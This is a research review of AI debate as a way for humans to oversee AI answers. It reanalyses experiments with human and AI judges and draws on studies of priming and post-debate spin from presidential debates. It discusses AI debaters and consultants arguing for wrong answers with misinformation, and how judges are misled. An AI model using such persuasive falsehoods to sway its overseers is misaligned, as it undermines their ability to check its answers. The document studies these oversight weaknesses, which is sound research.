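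For each claim, the judge answered "true" or "false" and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. After three rounds of debate or consultancy, during which the judge could ask questions, the judge answered again. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played all the debaters and consultants. They could cite web pages that the judge could not open. These pages included misinformation, so that the side with the wrong answer had something to quote.

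The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about 7 points. The figures in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the gaps between accuracy after debate and accuracy after consultancy. The sceptics' gap is smaller because their accuracy rose by 5 points in consultancies, while that of mainstream judges fell by 7.5. The sceptics' gap is also not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2). One caption gives *p* < 0.01 for it, but with about 220 sessions in each condition, 4.7 points is only about one standard error.

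A more serious weakness in the comparison with consultancy is that the debates had more practised and probably more careful judges. All 68 judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. These 51 were barely more accurate before the debates than the full group had been before the consultancies, so they probably did not know more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

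The rise from 63.2 to 70.1 percent does not depend on that comparison. But nobody answered the same question twice without a debate in between, so some of the rise could come from answering a second time.

### Who changed their answer

The percentages that Rahman and colleagues report imply that judges changed their answer in 117 of the 448 debates. Judges switched to the right answer in 74 of the 165 debates where their first answer was wrong (45 percent), and to the wrong answer in 43 of the 283 where it was right (15 percent).

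In consultancies the corresponding figures were 46 and 31 percent. Debate was therefore no better than consultancy at correcting mistaken judges, but judges who were already right were half as likely to be talked out of their answer in a debate.

Judges in the consultancies also changed their minds often. When the consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge ended up agreeing with the consultant about 60 percent of the time. Consultants who were right persuaded 75 percent of the judges who initially disagreed, and those who were wrong persuaded 51 percent. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance, but these figures suggest that too much trust was the bigger problem.

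Mainstream judges trusted the consultant more. When a consultant argued against a correct answer, 61 percent of mainstream judges abandoned it, compared with 39 percent of sceptics. People who distrust official accounts of a pandemic may also distrust a chatbot, which would protect them from a misleading one. This probably explains most of the difference between 15.2 and 4.7 points.

Judges who were both confident and wrong are of most interest. Among judges with initial confidence of 70 or more, debate corrected 33.3 percent of those who were wrong and consultancy corrected 41.9 percent, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.29). Debate misled 13.1 percent of the confident judges who were right, and consultancy misled 26.7 percent.

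Debate corrected a third of the judges who were confident and mistaken, a larger effect than research on persuasion would suggest. Even a judge who is only 70 percent sure of the wrong answer has to move by more than 20 percentage points to change the verdict, and typical persuasion effects are about five points. Still, two thirds remained wrong after the debate, compared with 38 percent of the mistaken judges whose initial confidence was below 40.

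Debate also improved how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy, which is called calibration. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the judge's confidence as a probability and *o* is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and someone who always reports 50 percent scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, so judges went from slightly worse than that simple rule to slightly better. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Even after debates, judges who reported more than 80 percent confidence were right less often than they thought.

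### Weak beliefs about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people have strong views on, such as mirror-image molecules and very fast supercomputers. Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. This choice determined whether the judge's prior belief was right or wrong.

The judge then chose between two specific statements, each fitting one of the general ones. According to one, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so restricted an existing market. According to the other, the country funded exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved unworkable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated these statements for three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words, and the judge chose again. Each judge took part in only one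 session.

| Condition | General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Right | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | Wrong | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | Right | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | Wrong | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate raised accuracy by 16 points (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), and consultancy did not raise it at all. Judges with a wrong general belief gained the most but were still wrong more often than right. Their gain is not significant on its own after the same correction.

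In a third condition, 89 judges read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. After the debate about aviation policy, for instance, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Judges answered 58.4 percent of these questions correctly, with a 95 percent interval from 49 to 67 percent.

Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, because the figure is so close to the 57.6 percent for the question debated. But the interval for the difference between the two runs from −15 to +13 points, so the benefit may or may not carry over. The design also made it easy for the benefit to carry over. The debaters had to argue from the general statements, so a debate about aviation policy was largely about whether supersonic airliners had ever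 flown, and a judge convinced that they had could work out the answer about the accident. Few subjects on which people disagree have questions so closely linked by general statements.

### How solid the 57.6 percent is

Of the 92 judges in the main debate condition, 53 were right at the end. The 95 percent interval for their accuracy is

57.6 ± 1.96 × √(57.6 × 42.4 / 92) ≈ 57.6 ± 10.1

or from about 47 to 68 percent. This includes 50 percent, so the experiment does not establish that people who had read a debate did better than a coin toss.

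The evidence that the judges *improved* is stronger, because each judge answered twice. Nineteen switched from wrong to right, and only four switched from right to wrong.

However, the debate group started from unusually low accuracy. Its judges were right 41.3 percent of the time before they had read anything, compared with 51.3 percent in the consultancy group. The debate group gained about 19 percentage points more than the consultancy group, but about 10 of those points come from its lower start and only 9 from its higher finish. The final gap of 9 points has a standard error of almost 8, so it could well be due to chance.

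When judges' initial accuracy is low, it is also likely to improve somewhat even if the debate has no effect. The judges' average confidence was 58 out of 100, so many of them must have been close to guessing. If people who guessed wrong guess again, half of them will be right the second time. The experiment had no control group that answered twice without a debate, so the size of this effect is unknown.

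The pattern of switches suggests that guessing again explains only a small part of the gain. If it explained all of the gain, judges who began right would have switched as often as judges who began wrong. But only 4 of the 38 who began right switched (11 percent), compared with 19 of the 54 who began wrong (35 percent). At the lower rate, only about six of those 54 would have switched. Some judges may still have done better the second time because they had thought harder about the question, with or without the debaters' help.

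The same kind of calculation for both experiments shows a similar pattern:

| Experiment | Condition | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate corrected no more mistaken judges than consultancy did in either experiment, but in both, far fewer judges abandoned a right answer under debate. The two experiments used different subjects, models and ways of recruiting judges, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone. It suggests that the main benefit of an opponent is protection against a persuasive falsehood. For judges who are already wrong, an opponent ensures that they hear the truth, which half of the consultants never argue for, but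 also gives them arguments for keeping their wrong answer.

Consultancy also left judges in the second experiment with unjustified confidence. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while their accuracy fell slightly. After debates, average confidence rose from 58 to 68. In a larger sample, which included judges who went on to discuss the case with others, 61 percent of verdicts given straight after a debate were right. Among those given with a confidence of at least 75, 74 percent were right. Designers could therefore get more reliable training rewards by using only confident verdicts, though they would have to discard many. At a threshold of 85, Carro and colleagues kept only 28 percent of verdicts, and 75 percent of those were right.

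### AI judges with assigned beliefs

AI models already knew most of the answers in this experiment, so Carro and colleagues had to give them mistaken beliefs. In the main version, they instructed each model to hold either the right or the wrong general belief. The table shows how often five models were right about the specific question before and after a debate.

| AI judge | Assigned the right belief | Assigned the wrong belief |
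|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further toward whichever belief they started with, but Claude Sonnet 4's shifts are small enough to be chance. This pattern is called belief polarization, and political scientists have looked for it in people but seldom found it. The other three models, like the human judges, moved toward the truth regardless of their initial belief, although Gemini 3 Flash hardly moved.

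Polarization can occur without a reasoning error, as *Change My View?* (2026) also explains, but a simpler explanation in this case lies in the instructions. They told the models to answer from their assigned point of view and also to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, a model that prioritizes the first instruction will appear resistant to persuasion when it is only following the prompt.

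Without assigned beliefs, the results were still mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, which could be chance. All of these models have since been replaced by newer ones, so the results are better evidence that AI judges differ than that AI judges in general gain nothing from debate.

To imitate their human judges more closely, Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o each person's age, politics, religion and answers about COVID-19, and had it judge the same claims. With these personas it was right after 77 to 79 percent of debates, compared with 70 percent without them. But its verdicts after debates were no closer to those of the people it was imitating, matching them 66 percent of the time with a persona and 68 percent without one. A model playing a sceptic is therefore a doubtful substitute for a real one in research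 on how debate affects prior beliefs.

### Prior beliefs about the AI

A judge with no opinion on a question may still have prior beliefs about the AI that answers it. People who supervise an advanced AI system will usually know that it is very capable, and may know or guess which answer it favours. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation in two experiments where they told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

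In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right on three of the four. Everyone gave a first answer and then questioned the AI freely. Half of the participants first read two arguments the AI had written, one for each answer, which is close to a one-round debate without replies.

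People who read both arguments were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those who did not, but the difference was not significant. Neither group beat the AI's own 75 percent, so participants would have done at least as well by always accepting the AI's answer.

When the AI was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate (*p* < 0.001). The researchers had not planned this test in advance, so it needs repeating, but it fits their finding that reading a case for each side made people defer less to the AI. Talking to the AI multiplied the odds that people gave to its answer by about 5 on average without the arguments, and by about 3 with them.

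An improvement limited to the AI's errors is hard to detect in overall accuracy. If the AI is wrong on a quarter of the questions, raising accuracy on those questions by 16 points raises overall accuracy by only 4 points, which is the difference observed here. If a method also makes people doubt the AI when it is right, it has to gain more than three points on the AI's wrong answers for every point it loses on the right ones to raise overall accuracy. People who had read both arguments deferred less to the AI, and their calibration, as measured by Brier scores, was somewhat worse because trusting a source that is right three times out of four is a fairly good strategy.

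In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read the AI's answer and reasoning and then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received an AI-written list of points to check. Participants were right 73 percent of the time with the list and 74 percent without it, so the list did not help. Ten other people who searched the web with no help from the AI were also right 73 percent of the time.

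After their online research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, and it persisted when the researchers offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias. Participants may have found support for some detail of the AI's reasoning and taken this as support for its conclusion.

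That is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out another explanation. Laypeople searching the web may also find misleading pages on the questions the AI got wrong. If so, people who had never seen the AI's answer might have moved toward the same mistake, and ten unaided participants are too few to tell.

These experiments add weight to the objection by Kenton and colleagues that a consultant who is wrong half of the time is easy to beat. An AI that gives its own answer should be right much more often. The data from Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters. Their judges were right in 83.9 percent of sessions with a correct consultant and 37.4 percent of sessions with a mistaken one. If judges responded in the same way to a consultant who was right with probability *q*, their accuracy would be

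83.9*q* + 37.4(1 − *q*)

At *q* = 0.5 this comes to about 60 percent, as in the experiment. At *q* = 0.75 it is 72 percent, slightly above the 70 percent judges achieved with debate. The two methods do equally well when the consultant is right about 70 percent of the time.

So someone who just wants good answers from a fairly reliable AI may gain nothing from debate over asking it directly. For training, what happens when the AI is wrong matters more. Those judges accepted a mistaken consultant's answer 63 percent of the time, and in training each acceptance would have rewarded the model for a wrong answer. After debates, they chose the wrong answer 30 percent of the time.

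Designers can also reduce the influence of beliefs about the AI. If two copies of the same model argue for assigned answers, the judge does not have to know which answer the model would have given on its own. This works only if the judge cannot guess that answer, so it fails when the question is whether an AI system is safe, because any judge can guess what the system would say.

### What the results mean for the theories of persuasion

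In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, among judges whose general belief was wrong, the share who gave the right answer more than doubled. Among the judges recruited by Rahman and colleagues, even the sceptics and the very confident moved toward the truth more often than away from it. These results, like those of the death penalty experiments, contradict the strong form of cognitive consistency, which holds that people accept only what fits their views.

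A weaker form of the claim remains plausible. Confident judges changed a wrong answer about half as often as unconfident ones, and the freelancers' confidence in the AI grew with whatever they found online. But the first result also follows from Bayes' rule. These experiments cannot distinguish bias from an ordinary reluctance to abandon a belief one thinks is well supported.

The COVID-19 results look like a clear case of the parallel updating that Coppock describes. Debate raised the accuracy of mainstream judges by 6.9 points and that of sceptics by 7.0, leaving the gap between them at about 2 points. In a panel discussion of Coppock's book, Mutz and Druckman discussed the concern that groups moving in parallel never reach agreement. This matters less for AI debate than for politics, because two judges can differ in confidence as long as both give the correct answer a probability above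 50 percent.

But the match is less impressive than it looks, because Coppock's claim is about what people believe, and these figures show how often they were right. Parallel gains in accuracy would count as parallel updating only if mainstream judges and sceptics had tended to give opposite answers, and their initial accuracy suggests that they often did not. In the other experiment, the gap between judges with right and wrong general beliefs shrank from 42 points before the debate to 26 afterwards. This is only weak evidence against parallel updating, because each group had fewer than 50 judges and one had much more room to improve.

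### Judges of factual claims and political partisans

A judge of factual claims will probably be easier to persuade than a partisan watching a candidate debate. A partisan who admits that her candidate was wrong about unemployment concedes something to the other side, and her friends may hear about it, whereas a judge loses nothing by changing his mind about supercomputers. The partisan also has other reasons to vote as she does, and has often spent years hearing replies to the arguments she is about to hear.

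Carro and colleagues point out that the subjects on which people hold the strongest prior beliefs often have no agreed answer against which to measure accuracy. Experimenters therefore cannot simply recruit partisans to judge political questions.

Claims about COVID-19 are the closest thing so far to political questions with verifiable answers. Almost everyone lived through the pandemic and formed opinions about it. In the United States, those opinions often follow party lines, and rejecting masks or vaccines became part of some people's identity. But researchers can check the scientific literature to see whether a particular drug helps patients.

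Yet the sceptics began with 62 percent accuracy and the mainstream judges with 64 percent. If their general views had decided their answers, the gap should have been much wider. Many of the claims had little to do with those views. Someone who thinks the virus came from a laboratory has no obvious reason to doubt that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure. On other claims, mainstream views could be misleading, as when a person who believes in masks rejects a true claim that cloth ones work less well.

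The judges in one experiment had strong opinions that often did not bear on the claims, while those in the other had directly relevant opinions that they did not hold strongly. Nobody has yet tested AI debate on judges whose strongly held beliefs point to the wrong answer. Researchers could do this with the COVID-19 material by keeping only the claims on which mainstream judges and sceptics initially gave opposite answers, and by asking some judges the same question twice without a debate.

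## Primed reflection: directing what viewers think about

Designers of an AI debate can do little about what a judge already believes, but they write the judge's instructions. They can ask which debater made the better case or which answer is true, and can provide a checklist or require a written explanation. Research on candidate debates suggests that such choices matter. In several experiments, people who watched the same few minutes of a debate thought about different things depending on what they read before or after it. None of these experiments could show whether a text made people better judges, because a candidate debate has no correct winner.

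Hwang, Gotlieb, Nah and McLeod (2007) used the term "primed reflection" in the subtitle of *Applying a Cognitive Processing Model to Presidential Debate Effects*, a paper on post-debate news analysis. Priming makes certain ideas come to mind more easily or seem more relevant, so primed reflection is thinking about a debate along the lines that a prompt or commentary suggests. Scholl, Pingree and colleagues (2016), in *Here's What You'll Learn From This News Story*, credit the same 2007 paper with a related term, "primed encoding", which refers to prompts that come before a message and affect how people take it in and store it in memory.

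### How a prompt can change a judgement

Scholl and colleagues illustrate the psychology with the trick question of what cows drink. "Milk" comes to mind at once because people associate it with both cows and drinking, and most people then reject it as irrelevant. A prompt can work at either step, by briefly bringing an idea to mind or by affecting what people count as relevant. Scholl and colleagues expect the second to have stronger and more lasting effects.

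Lee and McLeod (2020), in *Reconceptualizing Cognitive Media Effects Theory and Research Under the Judged Usability Model*, express a judgement as a weighted sum:

judgement = Σ *U*<sub>i</sub> × *E*<sub>i</sub>

Here *E*<sub>i</sub> is how well a candidate does on consideration *i*, such as the economy, and *U*<sub>i</sub> is how usable the voter finds that consideration, or how important and relevant it seems for the judgement at hand. Suppose a voter gives a candidate +2 on the economy and −1 on foreign policy. With equal weights of 0.5, the total is +0.5 and she approves of him. After a week of news about a foreign crisis, the weights might be 0.2 and 0.8. The total is then −0.4 and she disapproves, although she has not changed her mind about him on either subject.

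News coverage seems to have this effect on how people rate presidents. In experiments by Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982), which Lee and McLeod review, people saw news about defence, pollution or inflation. Their ratings of President Carter on that issue then matched their ratings of his overall performance more closely. Coverage of the economy had no such effect in a later experiment, perhaps because everyone already thought the economy important. When people give one issue more weight, they can also give others less. After the Iran-Contra scandal broke, foreign policy counted for more in Americans' opinions of President Reagan, and aid to Black Americans counted for less.

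A closer match between two ratings doesn't prove priming, though, because people may have adjusted their opinion of Carter's defence policy to fit their overall opinion of him. Lenz (2009) argues for an explanation of this kind in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*.

The formula helps separate three effects of a prompt that studies of debates often mix together. A prompt can supply knowledge, which changes the evaluations *E*. It can direct attention, which changes the weights *U* but not *E*. It can also get a viewer to elaborate, or think a message through and connect it with what she already knows, which may change both.

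### Background knowledge before a debate

People who already know a lot about politics may learn more from a debate than people who know little, which is a problem if debates are supposed to help the uninformed. *Closing the Knowledge Gap* (Jennings, Wicks and colleagues, 2022) tested a possible remedy. In the study, 543 people watched a nine-minute segment on the economy from the first 2020 debate between Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Half had first read a narrative text about economic policy, and the other half an unrelated text.

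The researchers propose that knowledge makes people elaborate on what they hear, and that they learn more as a result. The results fit this explanation, since elaboration statistically accounted for the link between prior knowledge and learning, and the economic text increased elaboration in much the same way as prior knowledge did. People who elaborated and learned more could also express their political opinions better.

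The evidence that the text increased elaboration is fairly strong, because the researchers assigned the texts at random. The evidence that elaboration caused the learning is weaker, because they did not randomly assign people to elaborate. Those who thought hardest about the debate may also have been the most interested in it. The text also gave people facts about economic policy as well as advance notice of the subject. A third group that read only a sentence such as "Pay attention to what the candidates say about the economy" would have helped separate the effects of the facts and the notice.

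In AI debate, priming most obviously applies to questions where the judge lacks a concept. Debates about short stories need no such preparation, but in the physics debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, reading a page on buoyancy beforehand might have helped a confused judge more than another round of debate.

### Elaboration that serves one side

Thinking more about an issue does not always make people's thinking more balanced. Scholl and colleagues showed this with 281 students and the dispute over embryonic stem cell research. Each student read a quotation from an invented expert, who said the dispute was about either ethics or political advantage. Neither version favoured a side. Half of the students then watched a news report of just over three minutes, which the researchers had edited to cover science and medicine but not ethics or politics. Finally, all the students listed as many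 reasons as they could for and against the research.

The students who read the ethical version and then watched the report gave about 20 percent more reasons for their own side than any other group, roughly half a reason more per person. The ethical version without the report made no difference, and neither did the report after the political version. So the quotation probably affected what students took from the report, as the idea of primed encoding predicts. The quotation did not significantly increase the number of reasons they gave for the other side.

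That contrast is less sharp than it sounds. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach significance, and the effect of the ethical version on reasons for the other side only narrowly missed it (*p* = 0.051). They also counted anything a student typed into a box as a reason, whether or not it was true. Still, the students were explicitly told to think of reasons on both sides, and most of the extra reasons they gave supported their own. A judge who starts out wrong and is told to "think carefully about the issues" could likewise produce more reasons for the wrong answer.

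Asking judges to put reasons into words may still help them learn. Price, Nir and Cappella (2006), cited by Scholl and colleagues, reanalyzed a long-running experiment with online discussion groups. They found that exposure to other people's reasons helped participants learn more reasons only by leading them to express reasons themselves. Khan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both had judges explain their verdicts, but neither team tested whether this made the judges more accurate.

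### Coverage of the contest and coverage of the policy

A text that comes after a debate can't affect how viewers take the debate in, but it can affect what they think about afterwards. Pingree, Scholl and Quenette (2012) studied this in two experiments. PsyPost's *Media coverage influences value of presidential debates for viewers* (2012), a release from Ohio State University, describes both.

In the first, 698 students watched five minutes of the first 2004 debate between George W. Bush and John Kerry. One group then read an article of about 400 words on the candidates' policies, another read a nearly identical article on their performance and character, and a third read nothing. All of them wrote how they would describe the clip to a friend, and the researchers counted the policy reasons. Wanting tax cuts to stimulate the economy counted as a policy reason, but "I would like more tax cuts"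 did not.

Students who had read about the performance gave the fewest policy reasons, those who had read about policy gave the most, and those who had read nothing were in between. In the second experiment, 1,207 students at three universities watched six minutes of the first 2008 debate between Barack Obama and John McCain, and the policy article again produced more policy reasons than the performance article.

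However, Scholl and colleagues report that when the students in the 2012 research were asked directly for reasons on each side, the articles made no difference to how many they could list. The students who had read about the performance apparently knew as many reasons as the others but did not bring them up unprompted. This fits with the article changing how much weight students gave to different considerations without changing what they knew. It also suggests a simple remedy in AI debate, which is to ask judges for the evidence, since a judge who has been thinking about style may still be able to recall it.

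Cho, Shah and colleagues (2009), in *"Split Screens" and "Spin Rooms"*, looked at a different outcome. The 301 students watched Bush and Kerry debate nuclear weapons in North Korea and Iran for five minutes, either in the traditional format, which showed only the speaker, or on a split screen that always showed both candidates. The students then read a news story about either the candidates' policies or their performance. In the policy story, an adviser to Bush said that Kerry's approach to North Korea would not work. In the performance story, the same adviser said that Kerry "came off as smug and aloof", and Kerry's side called Bush irritated and impatient.

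Students who read the performance story rated the candidates as less civil. They also agreed more strongly that the clip gave them insight into the candidates' characters, especially if they had watched on a split screen. Cho and colleagues point out that "insight" here means only that students felt able to judge character, not that they judged it accurately. Together, the split screen and the performance story also lowered trust in government and politicians, though neither did so alone.

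The performance story did more than direct attention, because it also described one candidate as smug and the other as impatient. Some students may have just believed the advisers, in which case the result reflects commentary that supplies a verdict more than it reflects priming. A cleaner test would ask viewers to think about the candidates' manner without describing it.

These two results are probably not independent either. Cho and colleagues say their students were part of a larger experiment with 698 participants, which also included an audio version and a group with no news story. The Ohio State release gives the same number of students, clip length, debate, and timing of two weeks before the election. With an even split across three formats and three story conditions, four of the nine groups would contain about 310 people, close to the 301 in the split-screen study. The 2008 experiment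 is therefore the only independent replication of the effect on policy reasons.

### Which prompts could make a judge more accurate

| What the prompt does | Example for an AI debate | Likely effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies knowledge | A page on buoyancy before a debate about melting ice | Better, if the page is correct and the judge lacked the concept |
| Directs attention to performance | "Who argued better?" | Depends on whether the better arguer is usually right |
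| Directs attention to evidence | "Which answer is correct, and which evidence shows it?" | Better, if the judge had been relying on style |
| Prompts elaboration | "Write down the best evidence for each answer before you decide" | Uncertain, because the judge may add reasons for a mistaken belief |

Directing attention by itself changes only the standard people judge by. It raises accuracy if the new standard follows the truth more closely than the old one, which depends on the debates, not the judge. A standard for judging AI debates is bad if it leads to wrong answers, whereas nobody can say that a voter who cares about character is using the wrong standard.

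In the original proposal for AI debate, the judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. This question is partly about the debaters' performance and partly about which answer is correct. A judge could decide that one debater gave more useful facts but defended the wrong answer. That judge would choose this debater under the original instruction, but the opponent if told to pick the correct answer.

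### One transcript and two questions

Imagine a debate about whether a town's new bus lane shortened the average journey. Both debaters have read the town's report, which the judge has not seen, and software marks exact quotations from it. Alice says the lane did shorten the journey. She writes clearly, replies to every point, and quotes a sentence saying that passengers found their trips noticeably quicker. Bob says it did not. He is repetitive and hard to follow, but he quotes the average times, which were 31 minutes before the lane opened and 33 minutes after. Alice replies, without quoting anything, that roadworks distorted the second figure. Bob ignores this and repeats his quotation.

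A judge who has to say who argued better will probably choose Alice. She answered her opponent, and he did not answer her.

A judge who has to write down which answer is correct, and which evidence shows it, will probably choose Bob. The passengers' impression supports Alice's answer, and the measured times support Bob's. Roadworks would matter if they had happened, but Alice had the report in front of her and quoted nothing about them.

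The formula of Lee and McLeod shows how both judges can read the transcript in the same way. Say that both put Alice 3 points ahead on the quality of her presentation and replies, and Bob 2 points ahead on evidence. With weights of 0.7 for presentation and 0.3 for evidence, Alice leads by

0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5

With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, Bob leads by 1. The verdict changes when the weight on presentation falls below 0.4.

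If the times in the report are reliable, the question about evidence leads to the right answer. But it would mislead the judge if the report did mention roadworks and Alice had failed to quote the passage. The quality of replies is also relevant to the truth. The theory behind AI debate assumes that a debater who has a good answer to an objection will give it, so Bob's silence about the roadworks is some evidence against him. The strength of that evidence depends on his skill. If both debaters are excellent, an unanswered objection probably has no answer, and "Who argued better?" comes close to asking who is right. If one of them is clumsy, as GPT-4 was with quotations in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debater who argued better may be wrong.

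### What experiments with judges have varied

No experiment seems to have randomly assigned human judges of AI debates to different instructions and compared their accuracy, though a few results come close. It is therefore untested whether prompts affect these judges as they affect television viewers.

Recchia and colleagues gave half of their freelancers an AI-written list, the nearest thing to a checklist, and it did not help. But the freelancers were not judging a debate, and the list covered what to look up rather than what standard to apply.

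Khan and colleagues told all of their judges to trust only marked quotations, so their experiment cannot show how much this instruction contributed to the judges' accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that judges who cited physical evidence in a detective story were more often right. But careful readers may be more likely both to cite such evidence and to solve the case, so telling judges to cite evidence would not necessarily make them more accurate.

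The wording of instructions can matter with AI judges. In one pairing of models that Elasky and colleagues tested, a simpler prompt cut the gain from debate by about half. The beliefs that Carro and colleagues assigned to their AI judges may be another example. Such tests are easy to run because an AI model can judge the same transcript under two instructions with no memory of having seen it before. But people may respond to the instructions differently than AI judges do.

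Experimenters could test human judges with transcripts of debates that have known answers, making sure that the honest debater is the less fluent one in half of them. They would randomly give each judge either one of the two questions from the bus-lane example or no special instruction. They would need about 290 independent verdicts for each of these three conditions, or 870 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70 to 80 percent. This is feasible, since Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts.

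A useful experiment would also vary when judges receive the question. The stem-cell experiment suggests that a prompt beforehand affects what people take in, while the 2012 experiments suggest that an article afterwards affects only which of their thoughts they mention. Timing may matter less for judges than for viewers of a clip, because judges can usually go back to the transcript.

### Whoever writes the prompt can steer the verdict

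If changing the weights can reverse a verdict, whoever writes the instructions can strongly influence it without saying anything false. In the bus-lane debate, putting "Did the debater respond to every objection?" on the checklist helps Alice, while putting "Did the debater give measurements?" on it helps Bob, though both look like reasonable advice.

A checklist can also influence judges by what it omits. Lee and McLeod argue that a message may actively suppress a consideration so that people stop using it, which they call reverse priming. They derive this hypothesis from their model, but a scoring guide might have this effect. If the guide awards points for accuracy of quotation, clarity and relevance, a judge who suspects that a quotation leaves out the next sentence has nowhere to record the suspicion.

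Judges may not notice any of this. Pingree suggested that people resist when they think somebody is trying to change their minds, but rarely notice a frame, because it only draws attention to thoughts they already have. His experiments did not test this explanation. If it is right, judges could find a biased instruction harder to resist than a biased debater. A biased debater also has an opponent, while nobody in the debate has the job of arguing against the instructions.

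Designers could give the debaters that job by letting them see the instructions and object to them. A debater might point out, for example, that the instructions reward measurements on a question where the only measurements are poor. These objections would take up some of the debate, and a dishonest debater could object to good instructions to cause confusion, so this approach would need testing too.

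Steering is hardest to detect when it favours the truth. Suppose Rahman and colleagues had told their judges to give extra weight to the position of public health authorities. Accuracy on COVID-19 claims might well have gone up, since experts had decided which answers were correct. But the judges would then have relied partly on the researchers' view of whom to believe, and the improvement would be weak evidence of how they would do on a question where the authorities were wrong. Experimenters can check for this by measuring an instruction's effect on accuracy separately for questions where the side it favours is right and questions where it is wrong.

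This check is not available for the questions AI debate is meant for, which nobody can answer independently. Designers can still write several instructions that all seem fair, give them to different judges of the same debate, and see whether the verdicts agree. Agreement would not prove the verdict right, since the instructions might share a bias. But if the winner depends on which instruction a judge received, the verdict should not be used as a training reward.

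## Post-debate spin and the influence of other judges

The designers of an AI debate write the judge's instructions, but they lose some of that control if the judge hears what other people thought of the debate before deciding. Voters nearly always do. Post-debate spin is commentary that tells an audience who won a debate or how to read it. After a televised debate it comes from journalists, campaigns and polls, and it takes three forms that could affect a judge differently:

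- **A verdict** names the winner. "Carter won" adds nothing about the arguments, but a viewer may trust the commentator's judgement more than her own.
- **A summary** selects and restates the arguments. It may remind viewers of a point they missed or supply a fact that neither candidate mentioned, and it can mislead by omission.
- **Visible reactions** are the applause, laughter or approval ratings of other viewers. They can reach a viewer during the debate as well as after it.

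Television commentary usually mixes all three. It can also change which subjects viewers think about, as newspaper articles did in the experiments PsyPost describes.

### Two debates in 1976

The best-known case of spin is the debate of 6 October 1976 between President Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter, in which Ford denied that the Soviet Union dominated Eastern Europe. In 1978, Frederick Steeper published a study of how the public responded to this remark, and Gladys and Kurt Lang published one comparing immediate and delayed responses to the first Ford–Carter debate.

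Market Opinion Research's *U.S. National Post Debate II* (1976) interviewed about 500 people between 11 p.m. on the night of the debate and midnight the next day.

| Time of interview | People | Ford did better | Carter did better | Would vote for Ford | Would vote for Carter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. | 103 | 44% | 33% | 55% | 37% |
| 9 a.m. to noon | 126 | 32% | 44% | 44% | 39% |
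| Noon to 5 p.m. | 148 | 21% | 48% | 45% | 43% |
| 5 p.m. to midnight | 122 | 17% | 62% | 37% | 54% |

Ford was ahead by 11 points on the night of the debate and behind by 45 points the next evening. The political scientist John Sides attributes the change to news coverage, because the remark did not register with voters until journalists had discussed it. Viewers had already heard Carter challenge it on stage.

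The change is probably smaller than it looks, because each row of the table contains different people. Ford's lead in voting intentions fell by 35 points over the same day, but according to Langer Research, polls taken before and after the debate differed by only one to three points. The late-night group therefore probably included more people who already supported Ford.

Differences in who was interviewed cannot easily explain the whole shift. Ford's lead on who did better fell by 56 points. Even if those differences caused the entire 35-point change in voting intentions, and all of the people involved named their own candidate as the winner, 21 points would remain unexplained. That remainder is uncertain because each group had little more than 100 people.

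A better-designed poll on the first debate, on 23 September, found no shift. For Market Opinion Research's *U.S. National Re-contact Study* (1976), interviewers went back to people they had questioned two weeks earlier, reaching 266 by the day after the debate and another 492 three to five days after it. The two groups had started with the same voting intentions.

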